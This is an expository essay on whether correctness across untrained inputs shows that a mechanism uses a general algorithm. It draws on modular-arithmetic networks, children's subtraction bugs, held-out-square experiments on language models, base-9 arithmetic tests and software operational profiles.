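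With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair far apart on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they left three. A Clock network reduced to its three main circles still answered every pair correctly.

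Inputs and outputs did not distinguish the intact networks, since both were perfectly accurate. Zhong and colleagues had to examine the strength of the scores and how they changed when the codes for a and b changed slightly. For each of the main circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues also found perfectly accurate networks that used neither procedure. In one set of experiments, only about a third of the single-layer networks placed the numbers on circles. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. They left the detailed analysis of these networks to later work.

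McCracken and colleagues regard the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one abstract algorithm. They examined units from one of these Pizza networks and found that the units responded to roughly evenly spaced numbers, as units in a Clock network did. A unit that was strongly active for one number, for instance, was also active for the numbers four places away on either side. If McCracken and colleagues are right, the two procedures differ only in their details. But they too reached their conclusion by looking inside the networks. The add-and-subtract rule has the same full coverage and doesn't use circles, however it is described.

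None of this refutes the claim that full coverage is sufficient for having some algorithm. But full coverage doesn't show which algorithm a network uses, and a researcher has to know that to predict, for example, how the network will behave after losing some of its circles.

### Children who follow the wrong rule

The best counterexamples to the claim that coverage is necessary come from school arithmetic. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes a computer system built to detect a pupil's mistakes and explain why the pupil makes them. Brown and Burton looked for *bugs*, small faults in a procedure that the pupil otherwise carries out correctly.

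In one well-known subtraction bug, the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. This gives the right answer for 86 − 42, which is 44, but it also gives 44 for 83 − 47, where the right answer is 36. The pupil has a definite rule that can be applied to any two numbers, and follows it correctly.

This rule works if no column needs a borrow. Suppose two n-digit numbers have the larger leading digit on top and all other digits chosen at random. In any column after the first, 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits have a top digit at least as large as the bottom one. The chance that none of these n − 1 columns needs a borrow is therefore 0.55^(n−1), which is 55% for two-digit numbers, 30% for three digits and about 9% for five.

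A single borrow always makes the answer wrong. Even when the digits differ by five, as in 82 − 47, the pupil writes the right digit in that column by luck but gets the next one wrong. The proportion of right answers therefore falls towards zero as the numbers get longer, although the pupil does the same thing in every column.

Researchers have good evidence that children follow such rules. In *Repair Theory*, which drew on several thousand subtraction tests, Brown and VanLehn (1980) counted a bug as real only if it generated all of a pupil's answers on a test. A diagnosis had to predict which problems the pupil would get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer.

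An earlier report, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his errors were random. Whenever a column in a longer sum came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For 2975 + 1828 he gave 3191 instead of 4803. He made the same mistake in multiplication. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedures.

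A defender of necessity can reply that these children have full coverage of a different function, g, which takes the difference between the two digits in each column, ignoring which is larger. The pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger is right about g on every input and so has a general algorithm for g, though not for subtraction. The example is therefore consistent with necessity in a narrow sense, because the criterion is worded to be about having a general algorithm *for f*.

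However, if the reply is used to show that coverage is necessary for having any algorithm at all, the claim becomes trivially true, because no mechanism that gives definite answers could fail the test. Every such mechanism has full coverage of some function, namely the one that lists its own answers. For example, the 30% table that outputs 0 for a missing entry gives the correct value of the function "the stored sum if there is one, and otherwise 0" for every input. To avoid this, something other than the mechanism's own answers has to determine the target function.

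Treating the pupil's rule as a perfect method for g also hides its connection with subtraction. Brown and VanLehn found that nearly all systematic errors were small departures from the correct procedure. According to their theory, a pupil who lacks part of the procedure eventually reaches a step that seems impossible, such as taking one away from a zero, and improvises a way past it.

Brown and VanLehn tested the idea with a program that removed pieces of the correct procedure, repaired the gaps and compared the resulting answers with known bugs. They acknowledged faults in their account of which pieces go missing. But if the theory is broadly right, many wrong answers come from students who use most of the subtraction algorithm and patch the gaps, and someone who looks only at g would miss this.

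Occasional slips raise another difficulty. Brown and VanLehn distinguish a slip, which is an unintended action, from a bug. A pupil who knows the correct method for subtraction but sometimes misreads a digit will not get every problem right, yet it would be odd to deny that this pupil has an algorithm. We could judge the pupil by the answers they would give without slips, but then we have to separate the procedure from whatever interferes with it. Block similarly argued that anyone who wants to discount people's failures from boredom or forgetting during a long Turing test needs a theory of the mechanisms behind the answers.

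### Coverage as evidence

Despite these counterexamples, coverage is still a mark of generality, but it doesn't show whether a mechanism works out its answers by a rule. The add-and-subtract rule is correct across the whole domain and calculates each answer. The complete table of sums is also correct across the whole domain but calculates nothing, so coverage can't distinguish it from the rule. The pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger follows a rule, but one that isn't general for subtraction. The 30% table isn't general and doesn't use a rule.

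Coverage can still be evidence of a rule, and how strong it is depends on the alternatives. In terms of probabilities:

P(rule | full coverage) / P(store | full coverage) = [P(rule) / P(store)] × [P(full coverage | rule) / P(full coverage | store)]

Suppose the only alternative to a rule is a store that has the answers to 30% of the sums modulo 113 and guesses the rest at random. To reach full coverage, it would have to guess 8,939 answers correctly, with a chance of about 1 in 10^18,352, so full coverage would be almost conclusive evidence of a rule. A store with built-in symmetry could do better than chance, so researchers have to rule it out separately.

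A table that a programmer has filled in correctly would have full coverage, and so would a rule, so full coverage doesn't help us tell them apart. If a language model's training data may contain reworded test items, a high score is some evidence for a rule, but weaker evidence than if the model couldn't have seen those items. We therefore need to know how a mechanism could have got its answers before we can decide how much its coverage counts, and the criterion doesn't take that into account.

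Wrong answers can also be evidence of a rule. If a suspected bug would make a pupil answer 44 to 83 − 47, and the pupil does, the error supports the diagnosis. The correct answer to 86 − 42 supports it much less, because a pupil who subtracts properly would also write 44.

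## Which untrained inputs should count

The criterion counts every untrained input equally, but an evaluator doesn't learn the same amount from each one. A right answer to 40 + 41 is weak evidence of a rule if 40 + 40 and 40 + 42 were both in the training set. A wrong answer about an athlete whom the training text never mentioned is no evidence that a model learns badly. Evaluators therefore have to decide which untrained inputs to admit to a test, and four conditions seem reasonable:

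- The target function is *defined* for the input.
- The mechanism can *receive* the input.
- The right answer *follows* from what training showed.
- Close training cases do not *give away* the answer.

### Random held-out items

Most tests use items that researchers hold back at random, as Power and colleagues did with the cells of their tables. The function is defined for these items and the network can receive them, but their answers can often be inferred from similar trained items. If a random 70% of the table of ordinary sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 goes into the training set, about 74% of the untrained cells away from the edges will have trained neighbors on both sides, either in their row or in their column. A mechanism that has stored 40 + 40 = 80 and 40 + 42 = 82 can then get 40 + 41 right by averaging the two sums.

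Success on random items therefore rules out a plain lookup table, but not a mechanism that fills small gaps from nearby entries. Easy items still belong in the domain because a general algorithm has to answer them too. The condition about close cases affects only how strongly a correct answer counts as evidence.

Failure on random items suggests that the mechanism has learned no general rule, provided there is a rule to learn. There may be none for facts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports about 1,500 athletes play. They define a pure memorisation task as one in which earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. If a model gives the right team for an athlete apparently absent from its training text, either it guessed correctly or the text contained the fact.

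Whether an untrained input should count when its answer doesn't follow from training depends on what the evaluator is judging. It should not count in a comparison of training methods, because no method could have supplied the answer. But if the claim is that a model can name any athlete's sport, a wrong answer counts against the claim even if nobody could have worked out the right one. Requiring that the answer follow from training makes the test fair to learners, but it doesn't make a mechanism any more general.

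Many tasks lie between facts and rules. Google DeepMind's team call them "memorisation with rules of thumb" and give the example of English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children". A model that had not been trained on the plural of "child" and answered "childs" would have applied the rule correctly. A test of whether the model has the rule should exclude untrained exceptions like this one, but a test of whether it can form English plurals should include them.

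### A square cut out of the table

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, removed the close cases on purpose. Their method, Leave-Square-Out, cuts a solid square out of a table of problems, trains a model on everything else and tests it inside the square. They applied it to five tasks:

- ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99
- addition modulo 113
- addition in base 9
- the linear function a + 2b + 3
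- a word problem that gives the number of heads and legs on a farm and asks how many rabbits and chickens there are

Hu and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, and the larger GPT-2-medium. Both had already learned from ordinary text before they were trained further on each task. The standard gap was a square of 441 cases, out of roughly 10,000, left out of training. For ordinary addition it was centred on 50 + 50, so the training set lacked that sum but still contained 50 + 20, 20 + 50 and 30 + 70. Every number in the gap also appeared in training cases outside it. Because the square was centred on the diagonal of the table, the reverse of each missing pair was missing too, so a model couldn't answer by recalling the same pair in the opposite order.

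When the training set was a random 70% of the table, the models reached 100% accuracy on the remaining cases in every task. When only the square was removed, they trained on over 95% of the table but failed on many cases inside the square. They were usually correct near its edges and wrong towards the middle. Hu and colleagues call these regions "holes". Holes also appeared when they moved the square, and when they extended the table to numbers below 500 and enlarged the square in proportion. When the square was only 10 wide, GPT-2 answered every case in it correctly.

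They also trained the models to write out the addition digit by digit before answering. This greatly raised accuracy in the larger squares and changed the shape of the holes. With the standard gap, GPT-2 could now do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum requires the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, which no training example contained because every pair of numbers in the forties lay in the gap. The models succeeded when training had shown every step they needed and failed otherwise.

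Larger models also scored lower in the gap than on a random split. Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch on base-9 addition, scored 92% on a random split and 30.2% inside the square. GPT-3.5, which had already learned from far more text, scored nearly 100% on a random split and 97.5% in a gap covering 18.5% of the table, with its few errors concentrated in one part of the gap. *Reasoning is Periodicity?* (2025), which proposes language models that represent repeating patterns better, later used Leave-Square-Out to compare designs on modular addition and a linear function.

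### Case-based procedure or missing data

Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers solve these problems by "case-based reasoning". They call a model case-based if removing certain training cases sharply lowers its accuracy on related problems, and rule-based if the choice of training cases makes little difference, as long as the remaining ones are enough to learn the rule. Calling a model case-based in this sense doesn't imply that it searches a store of examples. The holes meet this definition of case-based reasoning, but the definition concerns what happens when a model is trained on different data, not how any one network gets its answers.

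Hu and colleagues trained five networks on addition modulo 59 with the settings of Zhong and colleagues, but removed a square with about 8% of the pairs from the training set. All five networks had holes. With a random split, Zhong and colleagues had found perfectly accurate networks that used the Clock or the Pizza. The holes show that learning a general procedure depended on which pairs were in the training set, and Hu and colleagues say much the same. They don't show that the earlier networks used a lookup.

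In that experiment, the network fails on the gap because no training pair combines two of the 17 numbers from 21 to 37, not because the missing cells lack trained neighbours. These networks start with random codes for the numbers, so nothing in their input indicates that 28 is next to 29. Multiplying every number in the table by 2, modulo 59, keeps all the sums correct and only reorders the cells. The numbers in the gap are then two apart, so every missing cell has trained cells right beside it. Since the network can't distinguish the two versions, it should do equally badly on both. Nearness may matter more for GPT-2, which could have learned the order of the numbers from text.

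"Missing data" therefore describes the modulus-59 result better than "case-based procedure" does. The network still fails the criterion, whatever the reason for its errors.

As a defender of the networks might object, the training set doesn't strictly determine the right answers inside the square. The trained pairs fit addition, but they also fit a function that equals addition outside the square and is always 0 inside it. The right answers follow only if the learner prefers simple functions, and the same is true of random held-out items.

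Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a case in which the training data do determine the missing answer. The task is to predict how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes from one step to the next. A cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and otherwise 0. Gray chose one of the eight possible three-cell patterns and never corrected the network's predictions where that pattern occurred. The three most similar patterns, which each differ from it by one cell, all have the opposite answer. Gray proves that several standard methods that predict from similar cases must therefore get the withheld pattern wrong.

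The later steps still contain information about the withheld answer. If the network predicts the wrong value for the withheld pattern, its next row will contain errors at positions where it does get corrected. An equation solver confirmed that two steps of data are enough to determine the missing entry, but one is not.

Small transformers trained to predict four steps in a row sometimes recovered the entry. They succeeded in 8 of 80 runs at first, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns that had initially failed. Gray also tested a different rule with 32 patterns, withholding 8 of them. All ten runs with four-step training succeeded, and none of the ten with single-step training did. Transformers can therefore learn an answer that the closest training cases contradict, if the training data determine that answer and the training method gives the model the information. Gray leaves open how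 often this happens in large language models.

Failures are harder to interpret when an experiment leaves a whole rule out of training. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) did this with visual puzzles that require finding the rules behind a grid of shapes. The models did well on familiar patterns but badly on new combinations of rules, which the study attributes to memorisation. But if nothing in training pointed to the omitted rule, a learner good at finding rules could also have failed.

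### Longer inputs

Adding numbers longer than those in training is a stricter test, because a learner that has only memorized whole sums has no stored answers for them and no similar sums to copy. Short examples are enough if the learner has found a method that treats every column alike. How long the examples must be depends on which methods the learner could have adopted, and there are theorems about this for some classes of method.

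Hu and colleagues tried to teach such a method directly by putting a short program for column addition into the model's input and training the model to quote and execute each line. The training sums had one to five digits. Llama-2-7B then got about 90% of nine-digit sums right, while a version trained only to write out the digits got less than 40%. GPT-3.5 exceeded 95% on twelve-digit sums after only 100 training examples.

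Success here shows that a model can follow a rule it has been given, which is a weaker result than finding the rule from examples. The models chose the right line of the program at every step but sometimes carried it out incorrectly, such as by removing two digits from a list instead of one. Occasional errors like these make even a sound method less accurate on longer inputs. At 99% accuracy per column, a mechanism would get only about 82% of 20-column sums completely right, so a gradual decline with length doesn't show that the mechanism has no rule.

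It is also hard to know which lengths are new to a commercial language model. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) divides its arithmetic problems for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 into "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" lengths, but the models' developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't check whether a given length was absent from it.

More recent models still make errors on long sums when they have to answer immediately. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers and write only the answer. Most of them already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Carrying errors and misaligned digits accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. These mistakes are consistent with a mechanism that uses much of the column method but sometimes carries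 or aligns digits incorrectly.

Room to reason before answering helps, though not equally for every model or operation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings and counted an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits were. Some of its results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Addition, lowest | Addition, highest | Multiplication, lowest | Multiplication, highest |
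|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |

GPT-5's 14.2% and 97.8% come from the same model, so the setting has to be part of the description of the mechanism.

Length matters much more in multiplication than in addition. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% for numbers of up to eight digits, smaller models collapsed at four, and every model failed at 15. Long multiplication takes 64 single-digit products for two eight-digit numbers and 225 for two 15-digit numbers, while addition needs only one step per column. A test that stops at eight digits would give a very different impression of the same models than one that goes up to 15.

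The exception in *AI-rithmetic* was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, whose accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers grew. Code execution lets a model write a short program and have a computer run it. M then includes the program interpreter, which already has a general method for adding whole numbers, so the model only needs to recognise the problem and copy the digits correctly. The combined system may well have a general algorithm for addition even if the network alone does not.

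### Familiar tasks in new symbols

A model that has learned a procedure that doesn't depend on notation should still add correctly when the symbols change. Hu and colleagues tested this by further training the pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, with a square of sums removed from the training data. This time the errors lay along diagonal bands inside and outside the square, with no clear hole. They then replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The model still learned the training sums almost perfectly, but the hole came back.

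The two tasks differ only in their symbols, so the model's earlier experience with digits must have helped it succeed with digits. Hu and colleagues suggest that pretraining gave it habits suited to digits rather than a general ability to learn rules. The model could still have had a rule for digits despite failing with letters, but any such rule was limited, because its accuracy fell from about 92% on four-digit sums to 51% on six-digit sums.

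The letters at least occurred in training. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) proved in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* that some learners can't succeed at all with symbols that never did. Suppose people learn that the words AA, GG, LL and MM are good, and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most will then say that YY is good and YZ is bad. A rule that depends on whether two parts are the same is called an *identity effect*.

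Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learning algorithm gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be a transformation of words, and let τ(D) be the same data with every word transformed and every rating unchanged. The theorem has two premises:

1. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Transforming the training words and the test word together makes no difference to the rating.
2. τ(D) = D. The transformation leaves the training data as they were.

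Therefore L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). The first equality replaces D with τ(D), which the second premise allows, and the second equality is the first premise. So the learner must give w and τ(w) the same rating.

Now let τ swap Y and Z whenever they are the second letter of a word. The training words contain neither letter, so τ leaves them unchanged, but it turns YY into YZ. A learner that satisfies the first premise must give YY and YZ the same rating, so it can't be right about both.

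Whether the first premise holds depends on the learner and on the way words enter it. In a *one-hot* code, each letter has its own position in a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. Exchanging Y and Z then merely exchanges two positions. Brugiapaglia and colleagues state the result for networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. It requires three things:

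- The transformation preserves lengths and angles between the codes.
- The random starting weights of the first layer are as likely after the transformation as before it.
- Any penalty on those weights depends on the sum of their squares.

Under these conditions, the ratings of YY and YZ have the same probability distribution, so any difference between them in a single run is due to chance.

The experiments used networks with one to three hidden layers, trained on AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, and each experiment was repeated 40 times. With one-hot codes, and with random codes at right angles to one another, the networks showed no sign of learning the identity rule for Y and Z. When each letter was instead coded as three active positions out of 26, letters could share positions and the theorem no longer applied. The networks then rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, but their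 performance was far from perfect.

YY meets the first two conditions for admission, since the rule has an answer for it and the network can receive its code. Whether the answer follows from training depends on the code. A person can see that the two letters are the same, but a one-hot network receives a 1 in one position for the first letter and a 1 in another position for the second, and no training word has connected those positions. Failure on YY therefore results from the learner and the code together. It doesn't show how well the network learned from the words it saw, but the network still lacks an identity rule for the whole alphabet.

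The same reasoning applies to modular addition when each number is a separate symbol. If neither 56 nor 57 appears as an input in training, a network that starts from random codes has no basis for giving different answers to 56 + 1 and 57 + 1. So it matters that Hu and colleagues included every number from the gap elsewhere in the training set.

### Altered tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) could not tell which test items were in a language model's training text, so they took 11 familiar tasks and changed the usual conditions while keeping the general method. For example, the models had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0.

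In the arithmetic task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. The sum 27 + 35, which is 62 in base 10, is 63 in base 9. The original GPT-4 answered 1,000 such problems in each base. When it answered directly, it got 100% right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. Writing out its reasoning first changed these scores to 98.2% and 38.6%. In base 8, the written reasoning reduced its accuracy from 82.3% to 60.2%.

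To check whether GPT-4 had misunderstood the instructions, Wu and colleagues asked it for the next whole number after a given one in base 9. It was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the gap. They concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. But with 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right. It could evidently use a suitable method for most of them, though it seldom did when given only the instruction.

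Success on an altered task is good evidence of a flexible method if the altered version is rare in the training text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 already appears on the internet. Failure doesn't show that the model lacks an algorithm for the original task, because a hand-written program for adding in base 10 would fail in base 9 too. The model may also fail because the altered version is harder, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average.

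A sum in base 9 could be a new input to the base-10 function or an input to a different function. Wu and colleagues treat each base as having its own function. They write the task as f_w, where w stands for the conditions, and describe their method as testing new variants of a task "instead of new inputs". If the input is only the pair of digit strings "27" and "35", the two bases must have different functions, because one function can't return both 62 (base 10) and 63 (base 9) for the same input.

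But the prompt also names the base. If the input includes the base as well as the two strings, a single function covers all bases, and base 9 is a part of its domain that was rare in training. Addition could also be defined on quantities, so that twenty-five plus thirty-two is fifty-seven in any notation. Switching to base 9 is then only a change of notation, like replacing digits with the letters A to I, although the carrying has to change as well.

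GPT-4's answers are the same under all three descriptions, so the experiment can't show which one to use. That depends on the claim being tested. Errors in base 9 count against "GPT-4 can add in whatever base the prompt names" but not against "GPT-4 can add in base 10". Evaluators who choose the claim after seeing the scores can therefore choose whether those errors count.

The scores are out of date because the models are from early 2023. Researchers still use the design, and *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes addition in bases from 8 to 16 among its tests. GPT-5's results in ordinary arithmetic are a reason to report scores on altered tasks separately for each reasoning setting.

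### Malformed inputs

Inputs such as "70 + + 60", or the numbers 200 and 100 given to a procedure for addition modulo 113, are furthest from the training data. A network with one symbol for each number from 0 to 112 can't receive the number 200, but a program can. The add-and-subtract rule adds 200 and 100, subtracts 113 once and returns 187, which isn't a possible remainder. The pointer procedure turns through 300/113 of a circle and stops at 74, the correct remainder.

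Both procedures are right on all 12,769 pairs in the domain, so the answer 187 does not make the add-and-subtract rule less general for the function it was meant to compute. But that answer does help an evaluator find out which procedure a mechanism uses, because the two differ outside the domain.

Bad inputs count if the specification says what should happen to them. Suppose it requires the message "number too large" for anything above 112. The pair 200 and 100 then belongs to the target function's domain, and a program that returns 187 for it is wrong. A language model can receive almost any text, so the question of how to handle bad inputs arises constantly. Given "70 + + 60", it might treat the second plus sign as a typing error and answer 130, or it might ask what the user meant. An evaluator can't mark either response right or wrong until someone has decided what the target function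 should return.

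## Whether coverage belongs to the mechanism or to the test distribution

After deciding which untrained inputs to admit, evaluators still have to decide how often to use each kind. A test of addition could consist mostly of short sums or mostly of long ones, and the same mechanism may do well on the first and badly on the second. The *test distribution* is the set of probabilities with which an evaluator draws the inputs. The *score* is the probability that an input drawn this way lies in the correctness set. If P(x) is the probability of drawing x, then:

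score = the sum of P(x) over every x in C

The correctness set C depends only on the mechanism, the target function and the domain, while the score also depends on the test distribution P. "This machine covers 83% of addition" could therefore be a claim about the machine alone or about the machine and a particular test.

### An adder with a one-column carry

A hypothetical machine adds whole numbers column by column. For each digit of the answer, it adds the two digits in that column, plus 1 if the two digits in the next column to the right sum to ten or more, and keeps the last digit of the result. It also writes a leading 1 if the digits in the leftmost column sum to ten or more. For 147 + 291, the tens digits sum to 13, so the machine adds 1 to the hundreds and correctly gives 438.

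The machine gives a wrong answer when a carry has to pass through a column whose digits sum to 9. In 147 + 255, the units sum to 12 and send a carry to the tens. The tens digits, 4 and 5, sum to 9, and the carry raises this to 10, so another carry should go to the hundreds. But the machine calculates that carry from the 4 and the 5 alone, so it adds nothing to the hundreds and answers 302 instead of 402. For 99999 + 1, it gives 99900 instead of 100000.

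A column whose digits sum to ten or more always sends a carry, and the machine catches it. A column whose digits sum to eight or less never sends one, even if it receives one. The machine therefore misses a carry only when a column's digits sum to nine and it receives a carry from its right. That carry must have started in a column that sums to ten or more and passed only through columns that sum to nine. So the answer is wrong exactly when a column that sums to nine is immediately to the left of one that sums to ten or more, which can't happen if no column sums to nine.

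Suppose now that all the digits are random. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 10 sum to nine, 45 to more and 45 to less. A two-digit sum goes wrong with probability 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, so the score is 95.5%. For longer sums, let p(n) be the chance that a sum of n columns contains no error, and build the sum from right to left. The nth column spoils a sum that was right so far only if it sums to nine and the column before it sums to ten or more. A column of ten or more can't itself spoil anything, so the chance that the first n − 1 columns are right and end in one is 0.45 × p(n − 2). Therefore:

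p(n) = p(n − 1) − 0.045 × p(n − 2), with p(0) = p(1) = 1

This gives 0.91 for three columns and 0.867 for four, and then:

| Digits in each number | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on random digits | 95.5% | 82.6% | 64.9% | 40.0% |

In long sums, each further column multiplies the score by about 0.953. The score therefore approaches zero as the numbers get longer.

Some language models seem to use a similar rule. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write a sum from left to right, check only one column ahead for a carry. In their version, the model guesses when that column sums to nine. A column can have 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, and only a nine forces a guess, which would be right half the time. They therefore predicted that the first digit would be right in 18.5/19 of cases, or 97.4%. Gemma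 reached 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. With one worked example in the prompt, they reached 98.0% and 97.5%.

That prediction treats the 19 column sums as equally likely. With random digits, nine is the most common sum, and the same rule should get only 95% of first digits right, so the close match with 97.4% is weaker evidence than it looks. Baeumel and colleagues have better evidence, which doesn't depend on how common nines are. They tested the models on five sets of 100 addition problems, each set with a different pattern of carries. The models struggled on the two sets in which the middle column summed to nine and did well on the other three.

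### One machine, four tests

The one-column adder gets very different scores on different tests:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Two five-digit numbers with random digits | 82.6% |
| A random five-digit number plus 1 | 99% |
| Five-digit sums in which no column adds to nine | 100% |
| 99999 + 1 and nothing else | 0% |

The main argument for treating coverage as a property of the mechanism is that an evaluator can change the score by choosing a different test, without changing the machine. If coverage were the score, the machine would become more general whenever its evaluator chose an easier test. But how the machine would answer 147 + 255 doesn't depend on how often anyone enters that sum.

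The correctness set C is also more informative than the score, because C determines the score on every test distribution, but the score on one distribution doesn't determine C. A machine with randomly scattered faults could also get 82.6% of the five-digit sums right, and its users would have no simple way to tell which answers to trust. Users of the one-column adder only need to check for a column that sums to nine directly to the left of one that sums to ten or more.

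However, C depends on the task as well as the machine. Someone has to specify that the machine is supposed to add, and for which numbers. Those choices define the claim of generality, and once they are made, C doesn't depend on how anyone tests the claim.

### No equal weighting of all sums

If coverage belongs to the mechanism, it would be convenient to express it as a percentage that doesn't depend on the evaluator. For a finite domain, an obvious choice is to count every input once, as the earlier definition of coverage as a share of the untrained inputs does. Addition of whole numbers has infinitely many input pairs, so they can't all be equally likely. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and zero probabilities would add up to zero. Any test distribution must therefore favour some pairs over others.

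Suppose an evaluator starts with one column of random digits and tosses a coin after each column to decide whether to add another. The one-column adder then scores 95.6%. If the evaluator instead stops after each column with a probability of one in ten, the adder scores 70.3%. Both rules give every possible sum some chance of appearing, and neither is more faithful to "all whole numbers".

An evaluator could instead test the adder on all numbers of up to n digits and let n grow. The score then tends to zero, so the adder's coverage of addition would be 0%, even though it gets 95.5% of two-digit sums right. The limit also depends on the order in which the evaluator lists the sums. The adder gets infinitely many sums right and infinitely many wrong, so the evaluator could list every sum exactly once with nine right ones for each wrong one, and the share of right answers would tend to 90%. Listing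 sums by length is more natural, but it is still a choice about what to count.

### Operational profiles

The purpose of a machine can determine how much weight each input gets. Software engineers have long weighted inputs by use because they can't test every input to most programs. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, tell developers to specify an *operational profile*, which lists a program's inputs and how often each occurs in use. Testers select cases in proportion to these frequencies and continue until the failure rate is low enough at a chosen level of confidence. One example, from the slides in Musa (1999), is a telephone system in which fax calls make up 15% of the operations. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gives a practical reason for this method, which is that the most-used operations will have received the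 most tests if a deadline cuts testing short.

Musa and Ackerman also distinguish a *fault*, which is a defect in the program's instructions, from a *failure*, which is a departure from the requirements when the program runs. In the adder, the one-column carry is the fault, and answering 302 to 147 + 255 is a failure. The fault is in the adder whoever uses it, but how often it causes failures depends on the operational profile. Their simplest model, which has a constant failure rate, applies only while both the software and the profile stay the same.

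*Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in a beta test, a trial before general release, differed from what its developers had expected. The paper attributes this to a difference in operational profile.

Testers may also depart from the profile on purpose. They can find faults sooner by avoiding repeated cases, but failures are then more frequent than in ordinary use. In an example from Musa and Ackerman, the failure rate in testing was twice the rate expected in operation, so the engineers had to halve it to predict how the system would perform for users.

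A supporter of this approach can say that generality is always relative to a purpose. Someone who adds household bills has no use for twenty-digit sums, so a machine's errors on them are no reason to reject it. The weakness of the approach is that any mechanism that is ever right scores 100% on some test distribution. The partly filled table of sums modulo 113, for example, scores 100% if the evaluator draws only stored pairs. The choice of weights therefore needs some independence from the results. In Musa and Ackerman's procedure for accepting software from a supplier, the buyer and the supplier agree on the operational profile from which the tests are drawn.

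Even a realistic list of inputs may not reflect what the adder is for. The adder scores 99% on "a random number plus 1", but it would fail as a counter. If it kept adding 1 to the previous reading, it would go from 99 back to 0 and never reach 100, even though 99 of every 100 additions would be right.

### Capabilities in general and in a particular job

Harding and Sharadin (2024) combine the two views in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, drawing on the philosophy of human abilities. They propose that a model can do something if, under some background conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing words from the model's probabilities. A model counts as "trying" to add if its output is best explained as an attempt at addition.

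They suggest testing this by changing the input. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the user has told it to output 57 whatever the question, it will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24. Its correct answer to 23 + 34 is then a coincidence and isn't evidence that the model can add.

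Harding and Sharadin separate competence from performance, which seems to favour the view that coverage belongs to the mechanism. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may make mistakes in poor light, but he still has the ability. A language model may likewise have an ability that a bad prompt conceals. However, the distinction is about background conditions, not which questions an evaluator asks. Better conditions wouldn't help the one-column adder with 147 + 255, so its errors there are failures of competence. The distinction doesn't determine how many such errors are compatible with being able to add.

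Harding and Sharadin require a model with a capability to succeed reliably across a range of suitable questions, and how reliable it must be depends on the capability. They also distinguish a general ability from one that is specific to a deployment, meaning the setting in which people will use the model. To decide whether a model can add in a particular deployment, an evaluator needs to know which pairs of numbers it will receive, how often each kind occurs, and how much inaccuracy is acceptable. Similarly, someone who has only memorised all the vases that an auctioneer will show them can detect forgeries for that auctioneer, even though they lack the general ability.

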